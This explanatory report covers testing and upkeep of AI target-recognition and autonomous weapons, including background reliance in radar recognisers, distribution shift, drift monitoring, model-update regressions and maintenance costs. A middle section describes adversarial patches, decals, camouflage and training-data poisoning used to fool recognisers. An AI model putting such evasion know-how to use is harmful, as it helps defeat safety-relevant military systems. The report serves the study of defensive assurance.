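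These provisions were not yet law in late November, when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on the final act. If the provisions are dropped, they may have another chance. Senator Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill the committee based them on, is in line to chair the committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

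Meanwhile the department is trying to field such weapons faster. An internal memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) sets an October 2027 deadline for a new command for uncrewed weapons to start work. The Senate committee's version of this command would have its own authority over operational testing (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). That could bring testers closer to the troops, but it could also make their judgement less independent.

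Hegseth has also limited repeat safety reviews of counter-drone weapons, some of which may use the directive's exemptions for supervised defence. His September memo, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, bars the services from repeating a review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This limit is sensible for a gun with fixed rules, but for a weapon with a learned component, the material change may be a new type of enemy drone, which the services will notice only if someone is monitoring for it.

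### How well autonomy predicts assurance problems

Autonomy affects how much evidence a weapon needs. Let *p* be the chance that the machine picks a wrong target, and *c* the share of those errors that an operator catches in time. The chance of a wrongful attack is then:

*p* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose the machine is wrong once in 1,000 selections and the operator catches nine errors in ten. One selection in 10,000 then ends in a wrongful attack. Without the operator, the rate is one in 1,000, and the machine would have to become ten times more reliable to match the rate with an operator. Demonstrating that improvement would take roughly ten times as many trials. Program managers can predict this extra testing early, because the plan for using the weapon usually determines whether an operator approves each attack.

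The value of *c* is harder to know. The Tornado's crew died even though a person made the final decision, because that person had a minute to decide, a misleading display and nobody to ask. An analyst who approves dozens of recommendations an hour may also catch few errors. Testers therefore need to measure how many errors operators catch. If operators catch very few, a tool that only recommends targets needs almost as much evidence as an autonomous weapon.

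Autonomy is a poor guide to how difficult the evidence will be to get. Phalanx is easier to test than the submarine detector, even though the detector attacks nothing. Autonomy is an even poorer guide to sustainment. A fielded weapon needs new tests when its targets, surroundings or opponents change, but how it recognises its targets determines how often that happens and whether the fix is a new parameter value or new training data.

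Autonomy matters more in legal and moral arguments than in testing and maintenance. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", an objection that better test results would not resolve. Human Rights Watch says the 2023 directive does not adequately address the ethical and legal concerns. Whether a programmer wrote the machine's rules is often the most important thing for testers and maintainers to find out, but it makes no difference to someone who believes that a machine should never decide to kill a person.

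## Whether behaviour is learned from data

A program office can write a requirement for a learned component, such as "identify at least 95% of tanks within three kilometres". This sets a target score but doesn't specify the right answer for any particular image, whereas the bomb-release lock's requirement specified the right answer for every height. The closest thing to a full specification is the labelled images that developers used to train the component. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls understanding "what requirements to test against" a fundamental and persistent challenge for AI testers.

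### What the training images leave open

Labels give the correct answer for each training image but not the reason for it. If every tank in a training set is on sand and every truck is on grass, a model can classify every image in the set correctly by telling sand from grass. A reviewer would remove that rule from a written specification, but a trained network has no written rules to review.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how far this can go in radar images. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes pictures of the ground in any weather, day or night. For more than 25 years, researchers have compared recognition software on MSTAR, a public set of radar pictures of ten types of military vehicle. Shaya also used ATRNet-STAR, a newer and much larger set that covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. For each test, Shaya trained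 one network on whole images, another on images with the vehicle blanked out, and a third on images with everything blanked out except a square around the vehicle. Their accuracy, in percent, was:

| Test images | Whole image | Vehicle blanked out | Only the square around the vehicle | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1 | 73.3 | 98.5 | 10 |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8 | 63.3 | 87.3 | 2.5 |
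| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8 | 6.9 | 30.8 | 2.5 |

On MSTAR, the second network received only a thin frame of ground from the edge of each image, yet it identified the missing vehicle correctly almost three-quarters of the time. The ground evidently differs between vehicle types, but the collection details that might explain why are not public.

The 73.3% proves that a network could get a high score by relying on the ground, so a high score alone is poor evidence that the network recognises vehicles. Because Shaya trained the networks separately, this result doesn't prove that the first network relied on the ground. The last row is more direct evidence of reliance. In new scenes, accuracy rose by eight points when Shaya removed most of the surroundings, which suggests that they had been causing errors.

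According to Shaya, researchers had warned about the background in MSTAR images by 2004, yet the dataset remained the main benchmark. Using a network that its developers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem either. With the vehicle missing, this network classified even more images correctly than Shaya's first choice of network, but it classified only 16.8% of whole images of new scenes correctly.

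### How many trials are enough

Without rules to review, testers have to get most of their evidence from trials. Suppose a component fails at a rate *p*, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

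The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, for instance, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Stricter requirements quickly become expensive:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700 trials to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Components that make sequences of decisions need even more trials, because each decision changes the conditions for the next.

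Independent trials are also harder to get than images. A drone that films one tank for 100 seconds at 30 frames a second produces 3,000 images, but they are nearly identical, so together they are closer to one trial. Shaya points out that radar images of a vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates too. But the official test for familiar scenes in ATRNet-STAR splits images at random between training and testing. Some near-duplicates are probably in both sets, which would inflate the scores in the middle row of Shaya's results.

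The bound on the failure rate holds only for the conditions that testers sampled. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and four viewing angles make 80 combinations, and showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in each of them would take nearly 240,000 trials. Testers cannot confirm from a network's weights that it treats snow and sand alike, so they cannot use the weights to justify testing fewer combinations.

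An overall score can also mislead when testers have sampled the right conditions in the wrong proportions. Take an invented recogniser that is right 98% of the time in clear views and 70% of the time when smoke or foliage obscures the target. If 95% of the test images are clear, it scores:

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%

On a battlefield where half the views are obscured, the same recogniser scores:

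0.50 × 98% + 0.50 × 70% = 84%

Errors rise from 34 to 160 per 1,000 images even though the software has not changed. Testers can calculate the score for any mix of the two conditions if they recorded each one separately, but not if they kept only the overall 96.6%. In either case, they can't calculate a score for a condition that the test didn't include.

### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a learned component was trained or tested and those in which it is used. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, as when smoke becomes more common. In a label shift, the proportions of object types change, but each type looks the same as before.

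A label shift can make most of a recogniser's alarms false. Suppose a recogniser detects 95% of hostile boats and mistakes 1% of harmless boats for hostile ones. If half the boats in the test are hostile, 99% of its alarms are correct. In a harbour where one boat in 1,000 is hostile, only about 9% are correct. Components that are not learned from data can have the same problem. Patriot's rule-based classifier faced a similar imbalance in 2003, when friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles.

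Learned components differ most from written rules under covariate shift, and the 2023 National Academies committee considers it certain that fielded models will face conditions absent from their training data. In Shaya's experiment, for example, the network trained on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. It was right 96.8% of the time on other images from those scenes, but only 22.8% of the time on images from factories, city streets and woods. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the data set, had already reported a severe loss of accuracy in cluttered scenes.

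A change of viewing angle also reduced accuracy. Shaya held the number of training images constant and varied how steeply the radar was pointed down at the vehicles. Accuracy averaged 57% when the closest angle in the training images was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not improve accuracy.

Tests with ordinary cameras support the same conclusion. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) ran publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames of soldiers and vehicles in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. A European consortium had filmed the footage in France and Norway. It was not public, so the detectors' developers could not have trained on it. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, without telling a tank from a car. The best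 one had an average precision of 29.3%, a measure that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms.

Extra training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities and suburbs raised one detector's score from 17.5% to 27.1% on aerial footage but lowered it from 26.9% to 18.9% on footage from the ground. These scores somewhat understate the detectors' practical value, because the detectors sometimes lost credit for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box they drew around it. A military developer would also train on military images, as Liezenga and colleagues recommend.

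Training a model on military images can make it more accurate on clear images but cause it to lose a larger share of that accuracy when the view is obstructed. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) trained the final layer of a general-purpose image model on photographs of 18 types of military vehicle. Accuracy on clear images rose from 55.6% to 88.0%. They also tested the model, before and after this training, on images covered with increasing amounts of simulated snow. Its average accuracy on these images, as a share of its accuracy on clear images, fell from 54.0% to 36.0%.

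Multiplying each robustness score by the matching clear-image accuracy gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before the extra training and 32% after it. The extra training therefore improved accuracy by 32 points on clear images but by only about two points in snow. The experiment was small, with roughly 30 test images per vehicle type, and van Woerden and colleagues ran each evaluation only once.

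None of these experiments used a fielded military system, so a planner can't use them to predict how much accuracy a particular weapon will lose. They do show that the loss can be too large for a modest safety margin to cover. The defence department's usual measure of maturity, the nine-level technology readiness scale, may not reveal this loss. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) points out that an AI model can reach level 7, which requires a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

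### Errors that come with high confidence

An obvious safeguard would be to ignore a component's answers whenever its confidence is low. Unfortunately, confidence can stay high when the component is wrong. A typical classifier calculates a raw score *z* for every class it knows and converts the scores to percentages:

confidence in class *i* = *e*^(*z*ᵢ) / sum of *e*^(*z*ⱼ) over all known classes *j*

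If a classifier knows three kinds of vehicle and gives them raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, it converts those scores to 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The percentages always add up to 100, so if a fourth kind of vehicle drives past, the classifier still divides 100% among the three it knows, unless its developers have given it a way to answer "unknown". A high percentage means that one known class fits much better than the others, which can happen even when none of them fits well.

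The US Air Force ran into this problem in 2021 with an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile, using a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant. Testers then switched it to a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but estimated its own accuracy at 90 percent. His figures were rough and he did not give the number of images, so the case is an example of the problem but does not show how common it is.

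Shaya also found that more complete training data on some vehicles made a network worse at recognising others, an effect that is easy to miss in testing. The network trained on 40 vehicle types, but for ten of them it had no images from the test angle. At a gap of 45 degrees, it identified those ten correctly 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had no images of any type from that angle. It misidentified 89.5% of the images of the ten types as vehicles it had seen at that angle. It was right 68.6% of the time about the other 30 types, so its users might well have thought it competent. Shaya calls the misidentifications confident but does not report the network's confidence scores.

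The same weakness affects estimates of accuracy in the field, where nobody has labelled the images. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) examines methods that infer a radar detector's accuracy from its own outputs, and finds that one family of them tends to overestimate accuracy under distribution shift, which is when a unit most needs a reliable estimate.

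### Opacity

When a learned component fails, engineers may be unable to say why. Shaya had the network, the training images and the test images, yet most of the loss in new scenes still has no clear explanation. Cropping out the surroundings recovered only eight points. The remaining square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle about 45, so much of the ground was still visible, and the network may still have relied on it. The radar reflections from the vehicles themselves may also have changed among trees and buildings. These causes would need different fixes, and engineers could not tell them apart by reading the network's weights.

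Explainability tools can help, and a common one produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. Van Woerden and colleagues used heat maps to study the effect of simulated rain on images of vehicles. In clear images, the influential areas were on the vehicle. They began to spread into the background when rain covered 20% of the image, and at 70% most of them were off the vehicle. Shaya also cites a 2018 study in which heat maps showed that a network with 97.6% accuracy on MSTAR relied on the background for six of the ten vehicle types.

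A tester could use such a map to reject a bad model before a field trial. However, a heat map shows where the influential pixels are, but it doesn't show what the network detected there or how it will respond to the next image. A map centred on the tank is encouraging, but the network could be responding to mud on the tank's tracks.

Some Air Force officials would prefer to limit what they ask of AI. One of them argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for uses narrow enough that operators have a good intuition for what the results should look like. This works when an operator has independent knowledge of the scene and time to think, but it is less useful to someone watching a screen in another country who sees the target only through the same sensor as the AI.

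### Inputs that an enemy designs to deceive

Statistical calculations based on testing assume that conditions arise independently of whether they make the component fail, but an enemy looks for conditions that do. A failure that would occur by chance once in 10,000 images matters a great deal if someone can find and reproduce it at will.

Enemies have long used decoys and flares against weapons with programmed rules, and engineers who know the rule can usually work out which decoys would satisfy it. But tiny changes to an image can cause large errors in a neural network, so the deceptive input may not look like a decoy. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) warns that an image altered in this way often fools other networks that do a similar job, even those trained on different data. Keeping a network's weights secret therefore offers only partial protection.

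Most demonstrations alter digital images, but an enemy in the field usually has to alter a real object, and the effect has to survive distance, light and weather. The evidence that it does is mixed. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports that printed patterns lowered an older detector's scores in an outdoor trial, but the researchers had full access to the model. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reports no detectable effect from printed decals. However, the trial could rule out only success rates above 13.3%, so its result is consistent with the 12.1% predicted in simulation. The paper also cites earlier physical trials that suggested a weaker threat than the digital work had implied.

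*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) studied shore cameras that look for explosive drone boats. Digitally added patterns hid a boat from the detector in up to 29% of attempts. None of the 420 patterns tested made the detector label a hostile boat as harmless. If the patterns had been an independent random sample of everything an enemy might try, the true rate of such mislabelling would probably be below 0.7%. But the researcher chose the patterns, and a determined enemy might find a more effective one.

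Ordinary disguise may be the greater danger. Houthi forces in the Red Sea have already used fishing boats as camouflage for attacks, a tactic that requires no knowledge of the system's software and can also fool a human lookout. A hostile state with access to the supply chain could also poison the training data long before the component is deployed.

### How much assurance other methods recover

Conventional software is an imperfect standard of comparison. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take almost 600 years. Engineers avoid testing every input by reading the code and grouping inputs that it handles in the same way. This is practical for the bomb-release lock but much harder for a combat system with millions of lines of code, where nobody understands every interaction.

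Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, acknowledges in an April 2026 paper that older automated weapons have had tragic accidents, but argues that engineers could trace the logic behind them afterwards. Being able to do so helps engineers repair a weapon, but it did not save the Tornado's crew. The 2023 and 2025 National Academies reports both conclude that established engineering practices still apply to systems that contain AI. Learned components therefore add another gap in the evidence to a process that already had gaps.

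Run-time limits, which are checks made while the system is in use, can close part of that gap by restricting what the system can do with a wrong answer. For example, a few lines of conventional code can stop a weapon from firing outside a permitted area, and testers can verify those lines in the usual way. This limit holds however badly the recogniser performs, provided the weapon's position is measured correctly, but it doesn't help the recogniser distinguish a tank from a tractor inside the area.

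Reifschneider tested a check that compares the camera's label for a boat with how the boat moves. If the camera labels a boat recreational but radar shows it approaching the port unusually fast, the system raises an alarm. The check flagged 94–95% of simulated direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots by boats labelled recreational, while a check on speed alone flagged 12%. Together, the two checks raised false alarms on 4.9% of ordinary approaches and on 12.3% of those by recreational boats.

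Those are good results for a simple rule, but they depend on how the boats attack. Boats that moved slowly enough avoided both checks, though they took longer to reach the target, and a late turn towards the port could leave about a minute of warning. Reifschneider also used recorded ship-transponder tracks instead of radar, so performance at a real port could differ.

Other checks try to recognise unfamiliar conditions directly. Shaya proposes sending an image to an analyst whenever at least one candidate vehicle has no training images from a similar viewing angle. The radar operator knows the angle, so the rule requires no improvement to the network. Shaya did not test the rule, and it would not detect an unfamiliar background. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) addresses the broader task of detecting unfamiliar conditions for drones,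 where developers cannot list in advance every visual condition the aircraft will meet.

Simulation makes it affordable to run large numbers of trials, such as the 240,000 in the earlier example, in conditions that would be dangerous or impossible to arrange on a range. But the 3/*n* bound would then apply to failures in the simulator, and testers would need separate evidence that the simulator resembles the battlefield. Shaya notes that simulated and measured radar images still differ. In Woo and Lee's experiments, the arrangement of patterns that worked best digitally did not work best outdoors. Simulation is therefore much better at finding failures than at proving that they are rare, because a few real trials can confirm a simulated failure, but an absence of failures may only mean that the simulator left something out.

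Formal methods offer the strongest kind of evidence, a mathematical proof that covers every input in a defined range. The 2025 National Academies report says that engineers can prove some networks robust, for instance that no sufficiently small change to an image will alter the answer. It warns that the techniques have difficulty with large networks, but gives no figures for the size they can handle. A robust answer can still be wrong. Engineers train networks to recognise tanks because nobody could write a mathematical definition of what a tank looks like, but proving that a network recognises tanks would require that definition.

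Proofs are more useful when a learned component has a few inputs with clear meanings. If a small network recommends turns to avoid a collision, engineers can specify that it must never recommend turning towards a nearby aircraft, and may be able to prove this for all the distances and speeds it will encounter. Formal methods and run-time limits might recover much of the assurance of conventional software for such a network. For an image recogniser, these methods can limit the damage from a wrong answer, but evidence that its answers are right still has to come from trials in the places where troops will use it.

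## Whether performance changes after fielding

Trials measure how a learned component performs with particular sensors and targets in particular places. Any of these can change after fielding, and so can the model itself. Drift is a decline in a fielded component's performance caused by changes in the world, and it can happen even when the component's weights stay the same.

### Four cases and how long the evidence lasts

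People often describe AI as software that "keeps learning". The phrase blurs four cases that differ in how long the original test results stay valid:

| Case | Example | When the original evidence stops being valid |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, stable world | A model that inspects one type of engine part with one scanner | When someone changes the part, the scanner or the surrounding software |
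| Frozen model, changing world | A mine detector that moves from bare sand to a reef | When conditions leave the range that testers sampled, whether or not anyone notices |
| Model retrained and released in versions | A tank recogniser that gets new weights before each deployment | At each release, and earlier if conditions change first |
| Model that keeps learning in use | A drone that adjusts its own weights in flight | At the first adjustment |

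Of these cases, a frozen model in a stable environment is the most like conventional software. Its weights don't wear out, so every month of good results in service adds to the original evidence. Few weapons stay in a stable environment for long, because enemies adapt, but a model used in a repair depot might.

The US Navy has found that a frozen model can perform worse in new conditions. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a request for research proposals, describes recognition software built for uniform seabeds with little marine life. In coastal waters, where animals and a varied seabed add clutter, the software is worse at distinguishing targets.

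Sometimes the inputs look the same but the right answer changes, which engineers call concept drift. The Houthis caused this by using fishing boats as camouflage, which made "harmless" a less reliable label for boats that looked no different. Software that checks for unusual images would not detect this change.

When engineers release a model in versions, testers know to retest each new set of weights. They have no such cue when a model keeps learning in use. Two drones that leave the factory with the same weights will differ after a week of learning in different valleys, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other. An enemy can also influence what they learn. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), which summarises a white paper by American, Chinese, Indian and European experts, lists continued learning after deployment as a source of unpredictability.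 Testers could still examine the learning procedure in simulation and verify fixed limits around it, but they could not test the exact model troops will use next month. A program can avoid the problem by freezing the weights in the field and sending the data home for retraining.

### The maintenance cycle

Upkeep begins with monitoring. The Navy's Project AMMO, which develops mine detection for underwater drones, uses software from Domino Data Lab. Military Times' *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how the Navy can use the software to see how well detection models perform in the field, identify failures and send out corrections. Monitoring requires a record of both the sensor data and the model's outputs. If a drone stores only the outputs, engineers may see fewer detections without knowing whether there are fewer mines or the model is missing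 them.

The most direct way to detect drift is to compare the model's outputs with the truth, but this takes many labelled cases. For an 80% chance of noticing a decline, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a unit needs roughly 150 independent cases if accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, and roughly 800 if it falls from 99% to 98%. Many cases are never labelled. Divers may inspect an object that the model classified as a mine, but nobody inspects every patch of seabed where it detected nothing. The unit therefore learns about false alarms much sooner than about missed mines.

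Without labels, engineers have to look for indirect signs of lost performance. They often measure whether the inputs have changed, for example whether the images have become darker. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that such measures correlate only weakly with actual loss of performance. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. The idea is that models which fit the old data equally well will tend to disagree about new cases that the old data does not settle. The paper reports good results on standard benchmarks and hospital data. Military use is harder because an enemy may find an input that makes all the models agree on the same wrong answer.

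Gradual change is especially easy to miss. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (Koebler, Decker and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that estimates how accuracy changes as conditions slowly shift, and requests human labels for new cases when the estimate becomes too uncertain. The method could suit a unit that can spare an analyst for only a few hours a week.

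Someone must then decide whether a warning justifies retraining. The method in *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) balances sensitivity to real drift against the need to avoid unnecessary updates. Updating a weapon requires new tests and can introduce new faults. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires program managers to set criteria in advance for further operational testing. Each program sets its own thresholds. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

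After the decision to retrain, people collect and label examples of the new conditions. In *Planning for AI Sustainment* (2024), Cruickshank and Kohtz, US Army majors at the Army Cyber Institute, use the example of a system that recognises threats from a tank or drone. They estimate 120 hours of collecting and labelling for a typical exercise, compared with 32 hours to retrain the model and put it back into operation.

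Ideally, engineers retrain a model by running the original training procedure again on the updated data, which changes the weights but not the code. The new model may still behave unexpectedly, because the same procedure can produce different models even from the same data.

The retrained model then needs revalidation, which means showing that the old evidence still applies or replacing it. Testers have to repeat the old tests as well as test the model under the new conditions, since it may have got worse at something it used to do well. The Department of Defense requires an independent test set that developers never see, and expects it to grow over time. If developers could see the test set, they might tune each version to pass it, even unintentionally.

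Getting an approved model to disconnected units is partly a transport problem. Cruickshank and Kohtz envisage data travelling from vehicles to brigade headquarters at least once every 24 hours, either over the network or on removable hardware carried by supply convoys. If new models return the same way, some vehicles will receive theirs later than others, and two tanks in one company may identify the same target differently, so someone must record which version each vehicle has. Engineers may also have to compress the model to fit a smaller computer, and testers must then check that the compressed version behaves like the one they approved.

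If the new version performs badly, maintainers can roll back to the old one, provided they kept it and it still works with the current sensors. The Department of Defense tells its testers to support rollback and safer fallback modes. But rolling back can also bring back the problem that prompted the update. If that was a new type of mine, the old model will still miss it, and it may be safer to switch off automatic recognition until engineers fix the problem.

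Parts of this cycle have become much faster. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit cut the time for an update by 97%, from six months to a few days, in an exercise in autumn 2023. Domino claims that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz within a week, instead of a year. These figures measure speed, not accuracy. Faster updates also make revalidation more important, because a three-month test that only slightly delays a yearly update can't be completed within a weekly cycle.

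### Why a better average can hide new faults

Suppose an update cuts a model's error rate from 5% to 4%. On 1,000 test images, the old model gets 50 wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong. Those totals are consistent with any value of *x* from 0 to 40 in this table:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 950 − *x* | *x* |
| Old model wrong | 10 + *x* | 40 − *x* |

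Suppose an update reduces a model's errors from 50 to 40 on the same 1,000 cases. It could have fixed ten errors and caused none, or fixed all 50 and introduced 40 new ones. Newly wrong cases can't outnumber the new model's errors, as *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) points out, so here they make up between 0% and 4% of all cases.

When an updated model gets a case wrong that the old model got right, researchers call it a negative flip. Negative flips are common. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of an image-recognition network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they gave different answers for 10.4% of the images. Yan and colleagues estimate that replacing one copy with the other would make about 5.2% of images newly wrong without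 changing average accuracy. Even when they replaced a much older network with a far more accurate one, about 3% of images were newly wrong.

These results allow a rough guess at how many new errors would come with the update that cuts the error rate from 5% to 4%. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the new model would get 3.8% of images wrong that the old one got right (95% × 4%). Real models tend to fail on the same difficult images, and in one of Yan and colleagues' comparisons negative flips were about 30% as common as unrelated errors would produce. At that rate, the update would correct about 22 errors per 1,000 images and introduce about 12. A commander might reasonably refuse the update if several of those 12 were ambulances that the old model recognised.

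*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that the obvious way to update a model, training it further on old and new data together, produces many negative flips. These are inputs that the old model classified correctly and the updated one gets wrong. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) reports that a model may also still classify an image correctly after an update but become easier for an attacker to fool, which an ordinary accuracy test would miss.

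Engineers can reduce negative flips. Yan and colleagues trained a new model to imitate the old one, especially on images that the old one got right. Negative flips fell from 6.44% of images to 2.35%, while the overall error rate stayed close to 30%. Averaging the answers of several networks reduced them to 1.70%, but required about 16 times as many weights, which may be too many for a small drone's computer. These experiments used public photographs. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes that researchers now also measure negative flips when they update language models.

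Testers can find negative flips only if they kept the old model's answer to every test case. Even then, they need nearly 3,000 cases without a negative flip to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, the same number as for any other failure.

### Who should maintain the model, and what it costs

A military can leave model upkeep to contractors, do it all with its own people, or divide the work. Cruickshank and Kohtz (2023), in *Acquiring Maintainable AI-Enabled Systems*, recommend dividing it. Service members would monitor the data and the model and retrain the model by following a written procedure. Contractors would design that procedure and replace a model when it became obsolete. In Army terms, service members would handle the frequent tasks of field-level maintenance, and contractors would handle the rarer, more difficult tasks of depot-level maintenance.

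The split exists because, according to Cruickshank and Kohtz, some models need retraining every day and others once a year. In their view, a model that detects vehicles from the ground needs retraining at least whenever the landscape changes, for example from countryside to city, or whenever the unit wants to detect different objects. That could happen several times in one operation. They advise program offices to estimate how often a model will need retraining by asking how often the data will change predictably, whether an enemy will try to fool the model, and how often the sensor will move to a new region.

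The paper's claim that all experts consider retraining necessary for any learned system is too strong, because a model that no longer learns may not need retraining if its operating conditions stay the same. Besides taking labour, frequent retraining can introduce new errors that break other software relying on the model. Yan and colleagues observed in 2020 that organisations updated their models only sporadically for this reason.

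The 2024 paper gives a formula for the labour cost. For every model and task, a planner multiplies the hourly rate by the hours and by the number of times per year, then adds up the results:

annual cost = sum over models and tasks of (hourly rate × hours each time × times per year)

Cruickshank and Kohtz apply it to an imaginary threat-recognition system with one model in one armoured brigade. Each year the brigade spends one period at a large training centre and holds one or two exercises of its own. With their figures for contractors, and with every task performed once at each event, the costs are:

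| Task | Training centre | One brigade exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | 40 h × $80 = $3,200 | 32 h × $60 = $1,920 |
| Collect and label data | 320 h × $75 = $24,000 | 120 h × $40 = $4,800 |
| Monitor the data | 160 h × $80 = $12,800 | 80 h × $60 = $4,800 |
| Monitor the model | 160 h × $80 = $12,800 | 80 h × $60 = $4,800 |
| Total | $52,800 | $16,320 |

A senior data scientist also spends 180 hours a year renewing and certifying the model, which adds $21,600 at $120 an hour. The total is $90,720 with one exercise and $107,040 with two. With one exercise, monitoring and labelling account for about 70% of the cost and retraining for 6%, so faster training software would save little unless it also reduced the other work.

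Cruickshank and Kohtz published a higher estimate, putting the contractor-only cost for nine brigades at about $30.2 million over 20 years. Three brigades have the system in the first year, six in the second and all nine for the next 16, before the numbers fall in the same steps. That makes 162 brigade-years at an average of about $186,000 each. The published figure includes inflation, but inflation of 2% a year would raise the $107,040 to an average of only about $131,000. A second round of labelling and retraining at the training centre, which Cruickshank and Kohtz consider possible, would bring it to about $165,000. The remaining gap shows how much the result depends on how often maintainers do each task. In wartime, a deployed brigade that retrained weekly, with 120 hours of labelling each time, would spend about $634,000 a year on those two tasks.

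By the same published estimate, the hybrid plan costs about $11.6 million (38%) less. It replaces two contractors with a captain, who retrains the model, and a staff sergeant, who does most of the monitoring and labelling. The estimate probably overstates the saving, because it uses the soldiers' salaries plus a few dollars an hour for training, and a soldier costs the Army more than a salary. But contractors may be unable or unwilling to work near the front, which is a reason to choose the hybrid plan even if it saves no money.

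The estimate leaves little money for revalidation. It has no separate entry for testing each retrained model, although the annual renewal includes some testing. Even if the data scientist spent all 180 hours on trials, running nearly 3,000 would leave less than four minutes for each. Cruickshank and Kohtz call their figures illustrative and say certification time could vary widely. Their slides suggest that model upkeep could make up a third of a system's total sustainment cost if contractors did all of it. More thorough testing would raise that share.

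The hybrid plan also leaves open who decides that a retrained model is ready. A captain who retrains a model during an operation can't easily wait for outside testers, but should not make that decision alone. Independent testers could give the brigade a locked set of test cases that runs automatically and shows only whether the model passed. This would catch many negative flips on familiar cases, but it would help less with the new conditions that prompted the retraining, because testers may not have examples of them yet.

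### Rapid changes on the X-62A

The X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments, shows how engineers can change learned software quickly and still fly safely. In 2023, machine-learning software flew it in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). That figure doesn't show how much of the learned part changed, because a model's learned weights are not lines of code. Engineers can improve the software after a flight, reload it and fly again within hours, according to Breaking Defense.

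Several safeguards made this possible. Safety pilots sat in the aircraft and could disconnect the AI independently, although they never had to during the dogfights. A separate automatic system monitored more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft within a safe range. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the Air Force had proven this system in the late 1990s and left its core unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022. The team also increased the danger in stages, starting with defensive manoeuvres and only later flying the aircraft nose to nose, as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour.

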